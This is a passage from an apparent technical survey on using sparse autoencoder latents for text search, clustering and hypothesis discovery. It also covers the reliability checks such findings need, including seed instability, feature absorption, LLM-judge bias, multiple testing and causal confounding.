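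$$q' = q - z_i d_i + \lambda d_j$$

The search then ranks papers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each paper's embedding points in the same direction as $q'$.

O'Neill and colleagues tested editing search queries through their SAE latents, using 50 queries per field. For each query, they switched off a random active latent and switched on an unrelated one, using only latents with very reliable descriptions. A language model acting as judge compared the top ten papers before and after the edit, and picked which feature had changed from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query to make the same change. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the judge was about 20% more accurate with the SAE edits than with the rewritten queries. Editing whole families of latents beat rewriting only when the aim was to reduce the emphasis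 on a subject.

This shows that the edits have specific, visible effects, but not that a researcher would find the new papers more useful. Few people want to add a randomly chosen subject to their query.

### Grouping by a chosen property

Jiang and colleagues use their SAE embeddings to cluster documents by whatever property the analyst names. They reduce each document to the set of latents active in it and measure the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared latents divided by the number that appear in either document:

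$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here is an invented example with three customer reviews:

| Review | Subject latents | Tone latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Oh great, forty minutes for soup." | soup, waiting | sarcasm, exasperation |
| 2. "Lovely, my parcel came in six pieces." | parcels, damage | sarcasm |
| 3. "The soup took forty minutes, but thank you." | soup, waiting | politeness |

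Reviews 1 and 3 share two of five latents, so their similarity is 0.40, while reviews 1 and 2 share one of six, for a similarity of 0.17. If the analyst keeps only the latents for tone, reviews 1 and 2 become the more similar pair, because they share one of two latents (0.50) and reviews 1 and 3 share none.

The program chooses latents by comparing the dense embedding of a key phrase, such as "step by step reasoning", with the embeddings of the latents' descriptions and keeping the closest few hundred. A language model can first expand a general request into several phrases, for example "news topic" into "sports" and "politics". Spectral clustering then treats the documents as a network, in which similar documents have strong links, and divides it where the links are weak. To describe a cluster, the program compares the documents inside it with those outside, as in dataset diffing.

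Jiang and colleagues first tested this on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, style (factual or narrative) and time focus (past, present or future). The filtered SAE embeddings separated the paragraphs along each of the four axes more precisely than the alternatives. Ordinary dense embeddings grouped the paragraphs by topic, as did Instructor-Large, an embedding model that takes an instruction along with the text. SAEs on the small reader model Gemma 2 2B also worked, but how well varied by axis.

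The more interesting test used 1,000 worked solutions to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. There is no correct way to group these solutions. Jiang and colleagues tried to cluster them by style of reasoning. To check the result, they gave a language model only the clusters' descriptions and had it assign each solution to a cluster. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it. With three clusters, random guessing would give 33%.

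| Embedding | Clusters and their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed (42%); money (94%); counting objects (98%) |
| Dense with an instruction | Time (52%); money (98%); counting objects (88%) |
| SAE, 500 latents for reasoning | "First" and "then" (75%); "so" and "since" (55%); direct solutions (73%) |

Only the SAE grouped the solutions by how they were written. Its average accuracy was lower, at 68% compared with 78% and 79%, perhaps because styles overlap more than subjects do. A solution can easily contain both "first" and "so" but is rarely about both money and distance. In the dense embedding space, each of the SAE's clusters was only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter than a random group of solutions, whereas the dense embedding's own clusters were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter.

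The gap in accuracy was wider for film descriptions, which Jiang and colleagues tried to cluster by how the characters are described. The SAE's five clusters averaged 40%, and one scored 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Clusters from the embedding with an instruction averaged 64%, but they mostly reflected genres, such as war films and crime thrillers, rather than how the characters are described. With all latents included, the SAE grouped the descriptions by their opening words, such as "The story of". The published accuracies for those clusters are identical to those for dense embeddings, apparently because of a copying error.

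Jiang and colleagues clustered chatbot prompts, chatbot responses and the Pile without asking for a particular property. Clusters from SAE activations and clusters from dense embeddings had similar accuracy overall, but the accuracy of the SAE clusters varied more. Of 50 clusters of prompts, one about films similar to particular video games scored 100%, and one described as "Simple 'What is the capital of' questions" scored zero.

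Clustering by latents can also fail because the SAE has more latents for some concepts than for others. Jiang and colleagues found no filter that reproduced the human categories in two collections of tweets, one sorted by sentiment and the other by emotion. The general-purpose dense embeddings failed too, although models trained for these tasks do well. Jaccard similarity gives every latent equal weight, so if an SAE has many latents for kinds of sadness and only one for surprise, the clusters may separate grief from disappointment and leave tweets expressing surprise scattered among them.

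Document length causes a similar problem. If a short document has 50 active latents and a long one has 200, their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 50/200, or 0.25, even if the long document shares all 50. When documents vary widely in length, clusters may therefore partly reflect length.

### Texts about a property and texts that have it

Jiang and colleagues study property-based retrieval, in which the user describes a quality of the text itself, such as a chatbot response that keeps repeating itself. Most search engines instead look for documents on a subject or answers to a question. When they searched chatbot responses for repetition, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave a high rank to a text about a related problem, the corruption of a model's context memory. The SAE's top two results were themselves repetitive. The first was a French passage that repeats "de la peur" ("of fear") over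 and over, and the second was a recipe that keeps listing the same diced tomato and onion.

The SAE can do this because it has latents that activate when a text repeats itself, whether or not the text mentions repetition. The search first finds latents whose descriptions resemble the query. A language model then discards the irrelevant ones and ranks the rest. Each document's score is a weighted sum of the remaining latents' activations on it. Relying almost entirely on the top latent worked badly on every dataset because the descriptions are narrow and often imprecise.

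Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark from six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each collection. Each query described a property, and an LLM judged which texts had it. The competing methods included embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, and BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. Because a description of a property may look nothing like a text that has it, some competing methods also used a language model to write phrases that such a text might contain, then searched for those phrases. The strongest competing method combined this approach with OpenAI's embeddings.

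The benchmark's main score is mean average precision, which is the mean of average precision over all queries. If a query has two relevant texts, ranked first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the query's average precision is 0.75.

| Texts | OpenAI embeddings with phrases | SAE | Both rankings merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
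| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |
| Average | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.492 |

The SAE did clearly better on three collections, about the same on two and worse on chatbot prompts. Merging the two methods' rankings helped more than replacing one method with the other, because the methods tend to rank different relevant texts highly. The paper describes the combination as better than either method on every collection, but the SAE alone did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

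Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE works best on texts like the chatbot conversations it was trained on. This fits the table only loosely, since the SAE lost on chatbot prompts and had one of its larger leads on short stories.

Scores varied widely between queries, which the averages don't show. For prompts that mix languages, the SAE scored 0.81 and the embeddings 0.24. For prompts with emojis, the scores were 0.48 and 0.07. But for prompts that ask for a story, the SAE scored 0.11 and the embeddings 0.72, probably because the SAE's top latent responded to requests for any kind of creative writing. The SAE was also much worse at finding robot or AI characters in short stories (0.27 against 0.58). Its top latent there had the description "References to artificial intelligence as a technology or concept", so this time the SAE, not the embeddings, searched for texts about the subject.

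An analyst can see such a mismatch before running the search by reading the descriptions of the chosen latents, but dense embeddings have no comparable descriptions to check.

### SAEs in ordinary search engines

Researchers have also tried using SAE latents for ordinary search, where a user wants passages that answer a question. Readable latents are helpful there, but the main test is whether they make search faster or easier to control without making it less accurate.

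Reconstructing embeddings well is not enough for this. If two passages match a query almost equally, a tiny reconstruction error can swap their order. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore add a second loss. They convert the similarities between a query $q$ and a set of passages into probabilities $P(q,d)$ that sum to one, do the same with the reconstructed embeddings to get $\hat{P}(q,d)$, and penalise the difference:

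$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{q}\sum_{d} P(q,d)\, \log \frac{P(q,d)}{\hat{P}(q,d)}$$

They trained their SAE on 8.8 million web passages from the MS MARCO search dataset and scored each method by averaging one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. Searching with only the latents, with 128 active per text, reached 92% of the original embeddings' score, or 77% without the second loss. On unfamiliar datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, the full method reached 81%, or 65% with 32 active latents.

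In exchange, the user can edit the search by adjusting latents. For a query about the primary focus of a university education, raising a latent for employment and wages increased the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Raising one for learning and development increased the number of passages on that topic from three to five. More recently, *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) used latents to steer queries and to study what changes inside a search model when someone adds words to a query.

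Another approach treats latents like words. Keyword search engines are fast because they keep an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so a search reads only the lists for the words in the query. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) builds such an index from latents. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made search substantially worse than with the original embeddings, even though the SAE was trained and tested on the same collection.

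Clavié and colleagues instead train a TopK SAE on the search model's vectors for individual tokens, using general web text. They add up each latent's activations over a document and take the square root, which gives a weight $w_j(d)$ for latent $j$ in document $d$. They then apply BM25:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_j w_j(q)\, \log\frac{N - n_j + 0.5}{n_j + 0.5} \cdot \frac{w_j(d)\,(k_1+1)}{w_j(d) + k_1 K_d}$$

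The logarithm gives rare latents more weight. In a collection of $N$ = 1,000,000 documents, it is 6.9 for a latent active in $n_j$ = 1,000 of them and 0.4 for one active in 400,000. The last factor rises with activation strength, but by less and less. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly it levels off, and $K_d$ corrects for document length. BM25 suits latents because, like words, a few are extremely common and most are rare.

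The table gives average scores on the 15 BEIR datasets. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Contriever and Nomic represent each text by one vector, while GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token.

| Search model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
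| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. Using the latents greatly improved the weakest model's score, made no real difference to Nomic's and lowered the strongest model's. Nomic's latents did better than its usual scoring on eight datasets, worse on six and the same on one. Clavié and colleagues also tuned BM25's settings but report that this made little difference.

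The gain was much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark that is easy for keyword search and very hard for models that represent each text as a single vector. Contriever retrieved 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results, and its latents retrieved 51%. But BM25 on words retrieved 95%, so someone with this kind of problem doesn't need an SAE.

Other researchers train the whole search model around the latents. SPLADE is a family of search models that assign each text weights on words, including related words it doesn't contain. SPLARE replaces the words with SAE latents and then trains for search in a similar way. Clavié and colleagues report that it makes moderate but consistent improvements. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) also combines SAEs with SPLADE.

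### Speed and storage

For a company with millions of documents, the number of active latents matters more than their meaning. In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compress embeddings of 4,096 numbers into 32 active latents. They add a loss that makes each text's latents easy to distinguish from those of other texts. They mainly compare their method with Matryoshka embeddings, which are trained so that the first few hundred numbers work as a shorter embedding. The table gives averages over three datasets for each task, and search time relative to their method.

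| Representation | Classification | Clustering | Search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding, 4,096 numbers | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 37.6 |
| Stella, a Matryoshka model, 256 numbers | 84.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary SAE, 32 active latents | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 1.0 |
| Wen and colleagues' method, 32 active latents | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 1.0 |

The sparse method loses very little on classification and clustering but about six points on search, compared with 11 for an ordinary SAE. Based on the times, it is about 38 times as fast as the full embedding, not 61 times as the paper claims. The comparison with Stella also favours the sparse method, because that method starts from a different embedding model and was trained on other parts of the same datasets. It still did better than Matryoshka models in a separate test on unfamiliar datasets.

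The saving in storage is even larger. A full embedding takes 16,384 bytes at four bytes per number. The sparse version takes 192 bytes, because it stores only 32 activations and the positions of their latents among the 16,384. Ten million documents would need about 1.9 gigabytes instead of 164.

### Which kind of embedding to use

For ordinary questions and topics, a good dense embedding is still the safer choice, because dense vectors gave the most accurate results in these comparisons. SAE latents save a lot of time and space, and they can match dense embeddings when the search model is mediocre or moderately good.

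SAE embeddings are most useful when the analyst cares about a quality that texts seldom mention, such as their style of reasoning or a habit of repetition. In search, however, a language model can close much of the gap between dense and SAE embeddings by reordering the results. When Jiang and colleagues had one reorder the top 50, the average share of relevant texts in the top ten rose from 76% to 86% for the SAE and from 73% to 86% for OpenAI's embeddings with phrases. Merging the two rankings before reordering raised it to 89%. An analyst who needs only a few good examples can therefore use dense embeddings and have a language model check the results, without running the 70-billion-parameter reader model. The experiments showed no similar substitute for SAE embeddings in clustering, where dense embeddings kept grouping texts by subject even when the instruction asked for something else.

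## How far can a pattern found this way be trusted?

Most patterns that SAEs find, such as a grouping of maths solutions by style of reasoning, can't be checked against a known correct answer. An analyst therefore has to consider what else could have produced the pattern. The SAE may have learned its latents partly by chance, the latents or the LLM judge may miscount a property, and even a correct count may not support the analyst's conclusion.

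### Would another SAE have learned the same latents?

An SAE's training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, and counted the pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

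Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the latent was active. An analyst of legal texts who used a different seed might never have seen that property proposed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to see which latents recur. Using a looser matching rule that compares only decoder directions, they found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The stable latents contributed most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones were active less often and mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their descriptions, compared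 with 11% for stable latents.

The random seed is therefore less likely to affect what an analyst finds about themes or attitudes than what they find about odd spellings and punctuation. Unfortunately, SAEs have been useful for finding small formatting habits that language models missed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupy much the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. In an invented example, one SAE might have latents for slow waiters and rude waiters, and another for waiters at lunch and waiters at dinner. When Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that recurred across several SAEs, the new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. For discovery, though, discarding the other latents would lose candidates like the country names, so it seems better to test hypotheses from every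 seed and record which ones recur.

An SAE's latents also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents after 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, rising to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that SAE's at 5 million tokens, so a low reconstruction loss doesn't show that the latents would stay the same with more data.

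HypotheSAEs trains on far less data than this, since 200,000 restaurant reviews provide only 200,000 vectors. It also uses far fewer latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more across seeds. None of these studies retrained a small SAE on a single dataset of reviews or headlines, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Such an SAE trains quickly, so an analyst can retrain it with different seeds to find out.

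### A more hopeful theory, and the importance of sparsity

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer an explanation of why SAEs differ. They assume that every embedding is a sum of a few features from one fixed set, which they call atomic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of this set, starting with the features that are most common in the training texts. On this view, two SAEs can differ because they recovered different parts of the same set.

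A test of the theory used two large embedding models and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15%.

This is encouraging for common features, especially since HypotheSAEs used 4,096 latents for the speeches in Congress. But the tests on size used 90 million texts, far more than most analysts have, and even a 59% match rate leaves a large minority of directions without a match. The proof also provides little information about rare features, which may be the ones the analyst most wants to find. All three researchers co-wrote HypotheSAEs, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

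The theory requires the right number of active latents per text. Chanin and colleagues, whom Peng, Kleinberg and Garg cite, showed that a wrong number makes an SAE learn directions that overlap because they mix concepts. For example, if a dataset about pets had separate latents for pets, dogs and cats, each text about a dog would need two active latents. If the SAE is limited to one, it reconstructs the texts better with a "pet dog" latent and a "pet cat" latent, and then no latent represents pets in general. Chanin and colleagues suggest choosing the number that leaves the directions least correlated. A simpler precaution is to double the number and see whether the finding still appears.

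### Would random numbers have done as well?

An SAE latent can be readable even when the underlying model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents' descriptions scored about as well as those from the trained model. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, and an SAE can learn to tell them apart. The latents from random models were simpler, though, and tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

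The result is more worrying for researchers who want to explain a language model than for those who want to analyze texts. A latent for the word "refund" correctly activates on reviews that contain the word, even if the reader model has learned nothing, but a word count would find the same reviews with less computation. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. In data analysis, such a comparison would show how many findings depend on the reader model's grasp of meaning.

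In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE without changing the language model. In one version, they kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point. A judge using descriptions of the latents could still tell texts that activated a latent from texts that didn't with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. They also point out that with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

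This control was only partly random. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, which left 36% of their squared length free to change, and the encoder trained normally. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the encoder, so that random numbers determined what each latent responded to, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. HypotheSAEs did better than raw embedding dimensions and principal components in a similar comparison, but it has not been tested against a control with random directions.

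### What the latents leave out

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while explaining 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, which Movva and colleagues used on preference data, was one of those three. TopK, the design in HypotheSAEs, recovered 43%. The test was severe because it packed the 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, but one would expect a network that learns by reducing its average error to favour common features.

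A ready-made SAE may have gaps for other reasons. In the one Jiang and colleagues used, the 6% of latents without descriptions may include harmful features that its makers removed. If a safety team searched a chatbot's answers with this SAE and found no instructions for making weapons, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the relevant latents may be among those removed. The team could add 20 harmful answers to the data and check whether the search finds them. If it doesn't, they need another method for that kind of content, such as asking a judge about it directly.

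### When a latent skips cases

An SAE's latent for a property can be inactive on texts that plainly have the property. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words that start with L. If the SAE also has a latent for "lion", that latent's direction can include information about the first letter, and the general latent then stays at zero on "lion". Researchers call this feature absorption.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that in their SAE with 2,048 latents, the general latent for words beginning with A was active on every word beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". In the smallest and largest SAEs, the corresponding latent was active on at least 87% of each group. The loss at intermediate sizes disappeared when they allowed more active latents. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that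 SAEs trained on small samples often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

Absorption can make a topic seem more common in one corpus than in another when it is equally common in both. Suppose that two hotels each have 1,000 reviews, 40% of which complain about dirt. At the first hotel, a general latent for dirt is active on all the complaints. At the second, 30% of the complaints are about mould, which has its own latent, and the general latent is not active on them. The general latent is therefore active on 40% of the first hotel's reviews and 28% of the second's. This 12-point gap is four times the threshold that Jiang and colleagues use and more than five standard errors from zero, so a significance test would confirm it. More reviews would make the false result look more certain.

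An LLM judge that checks the reviews for any complaint about dirt will find one in 40% of each hotel's reviews, which exposes the difference as false. An analyst who only plots a latent's activations over time skips this check and could mistake a false trend for a real one.

The judge can miscount too. If a share $p$ of texts has a property, and the judge marks a share $r$ of those texts and a share $f$ of the others, then the share it marks altogether is

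$$q = r\,p + f\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose 20% of the texts in each of two corpora are sarcastic, and the judge wrongly marks 5% of the sincere ones. If it recognises 90% of the sarcasm in one corpus but only 60% in the other, it will mark 22% of the first corpus and 16% of the second as sarcastic. This might happen if the second corpus is in a dialect. To correct for it, people have to read a random sample from each corpus and estimate the share of sarcasm the judge recognises ($r$) and the share of sincere texts it wrongly marks ($f$) for each one.

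### When one family of models does all the checking

The language models that describe latents are often closely related to those that judge the descriptions. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe preferences and GPT-5-mini to check them, while Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most description and judging tasks. The fidelity test gives some protection because it compares the judge's labels with activations that neither model produced. If a description names the wrong property, the labels should disagree with the activations.

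The fidelity test fails when both models misuse a word in the same way. For example, both might call any exaggerated praise sarcastic, even when it is sincere. If one model describes a latent for gushing reviews as "sarcastic", the other will mark those reviews as sarcastic, and the description will pass. If gushing reviews also get more clicks, the hypothesis "sarcasm increases clicks" will pass the test on held-out data as well. The hypothesis is false even though the statistical pattern is real, and someone who acted on the hypothesis would write sarcastic reviews instead of gushing ones.

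It is hard to say how common such errors are, but in Zhong and colleagues' airline reviews, the difference in complaints about legroom shrank by more than half when people replaced the model as judge. Using another company's model as the judge can catch quirks of the first developer's models, but not mistakes that all language models share. For a finding that matters, people should mark a hundred or so texts without seeing the outcome or the model's marks. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples across the whole range of a latent's activations, since a short phrase rarely captures everything that activates the latent.

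### Testing on texts that suggested the idea

Suppose none of an SAE's 4,096 latents is related to clicks. If an analyst tests them all, and the tests are independent, about 205 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The smallest p-value will typically be around 0.0002, which would look convincing if reported alone. Testing the same latent again on the same headlines would not help, because the chance correlation that made it stand out would still be in the data.

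An analyst who tests hypotheses on held-out texts has to correct only for the hypotheses that reach the test, often 20, instead of for all 4,096 latents. This works if the held-out texts were not used in any earlier decision. An analyst who tests 20 hypotheses, dislikes the results, changes the random seed and tests 20 more has to correct for 40 tests. An analyst who rewrites a description after seeing its held-out result needs new data to test the new description.

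A pattern that fails the Bonferroni correction may still be real. With 20 tests, a result has to be about three standard errors from zero to pass, so an effect whose true size is three standard errors will fail about half the time.

The split should also keep related texts together. Peng and colleagues list a latent for North Dakota and its communities among those from speeches in Congress. All three of the state's members of Congress were Democrats in 2005–07, so mentions of North Dakota probably predict the speaker's party. Held-out speeches by the same three people would confirm this. Putting all of each member's speeches on one side of the split would better test whether the pattern holds for Democrats in general.

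### What the headlines can prove and the speeches can't

A causal claim needs more evidence than a descriptive one. An accurate count can show that Democrats criticised oil companies more often in a set of speeches, but not that belonging to the Democratic Party made them do it, because members of the two parties also differ in their home states, committees and voters, and party membership isn't random. Causal claims about preference data face the same problem.

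Upworthy's headlines are better evidence. Upworthy assigned them to visitors at random, so if one headline for an article attracted clearly more clicks than another, the difference between the headlines caused it. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single properties. Its writers decided which headlines would express surprise, and those headlines may also have been longer, been more emotional or revealed less about how the story ends.

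The 16-point advantage of surprise could therefore come partly from something else. Suppose that 70% of headlines with surprise hide the ending, compared with 30% of the others, and that hiding the ending adds 20 points to a headline's chance of winning. Hidden endings alone would then produce an 8-point gap, half the total. A regression can adjust for hidden endings if someone has measured them, but it can't adjust for properties that nobody has identified.

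To isolate surprise, researchers would have to write pairs of headlines that differ as little as possible except in surprise, and show them at random. Even then, adding "you won't believe" also makes a headline longer and more informal. An SAE could help by showing which other latents change when someone edits a headline. The experiment would need many pairs, since each tests only one way of expressing surprise. The test of Tulu's "I hope it is correct" similarly varied the features of a prompt separately.

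### Does a final test make the earlier errors harmless?

Peng and colleagues rely on an independent test of each hypothesis, which will usually expose a false finding that came from a lucky seed or from counts distorted by absorption. The test can miss a false finding if it has errors of its own, such as a judge who misuses a word or an uncontrolled background variable.

Testing hypotheses doesn't reveal the patterns that the SAE missed. Training a second SAE with a different seed gives a rough estimate of how many there are, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose each SAE leads to 15 confirmed hypotheses, and 10 are the same. The first SAE found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the patterns, there are about 22 or 23 in total. The two SAEs together found 20, so they missed two or three. The true number is probably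 higher, because both SAEs are likely to miss the same rare features.

How much an SAE's errors matter depends on the purpose. A publisher who wants five ideas for better headlines loses little if the SAE misses a sixth, but a safety team that wants to know whether a chatbot ever does something dangerous most needs to know what the SAE missed. Some uses also have no final test to catch errors. When an analyst groups documents or chooses training examples by their latents, errors in the latents directly affect the result.

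### Checking one finding

Suppose an analyst wants to check a finding from a charity's 6,000 old fundraising emails. The charity knows which emails met their donation target. An SAE trained on the emails has a latent described as "mentions a person's name", and emails where this latent is active met their target 12 percentage points more often than the rest.

1. Before the search, the analyst sets aside 2,000 emails, keeping all the emails from any one campaign on the same side of the split. The 12-point gap comes from the other 4,000.
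2. She retrains the SAE with four other seeds and a different number of active latents. Similar latents appear in three of the four SAEs with new seeds and in the one with more active latents. She would still have tested the hypothesis if they hadn't, but with lower expectations.
3. She reads 40 emails on which the latent is strongly active, weakly active or inactive. It ignores the names of staff who sign the emails and responds to stories about people the charity has helped. She changes the description to "tells the story of a named person whom the charity helped".
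4. Two colleagues mark 200 emails from the search set for this property without knowing which ones met their target. A judge from a different company than the model that wrote the original description agrees with them on nearly all of the emails, and does about equally well on successful and unsuccessful ones.
5. The judge marks the 2,000 held-out emails, and the analyst tests this hypothesis along with 19 others. Of the 500 emails with a story, 59% met their target, compared with 50% of the other 1,500. The gap has shrunk to 9 points, but its p-value of about 0.0004 is below the corrected threshold of 0.0025.
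6. She looks for other explanations and notices that the charity tells more stories in December, when people give more anyway. In December, 68% of emails with a story and 63% of those without one met their target. In the other months, the figures were 53% and 48%. The gap is therefore 5 points at any time of year, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.
7. The charity writes 30 new appeals in two versions of equal length, one with a story and one without, and sends each recipient a version at random. Before sending them, the analyst runs both versions through the SAE and finds that the stories have also made the emails sadder. She asks the writers to make half of the stories cheerful, so that the experiment can distinguish the effect of a story from the effect of sadness.
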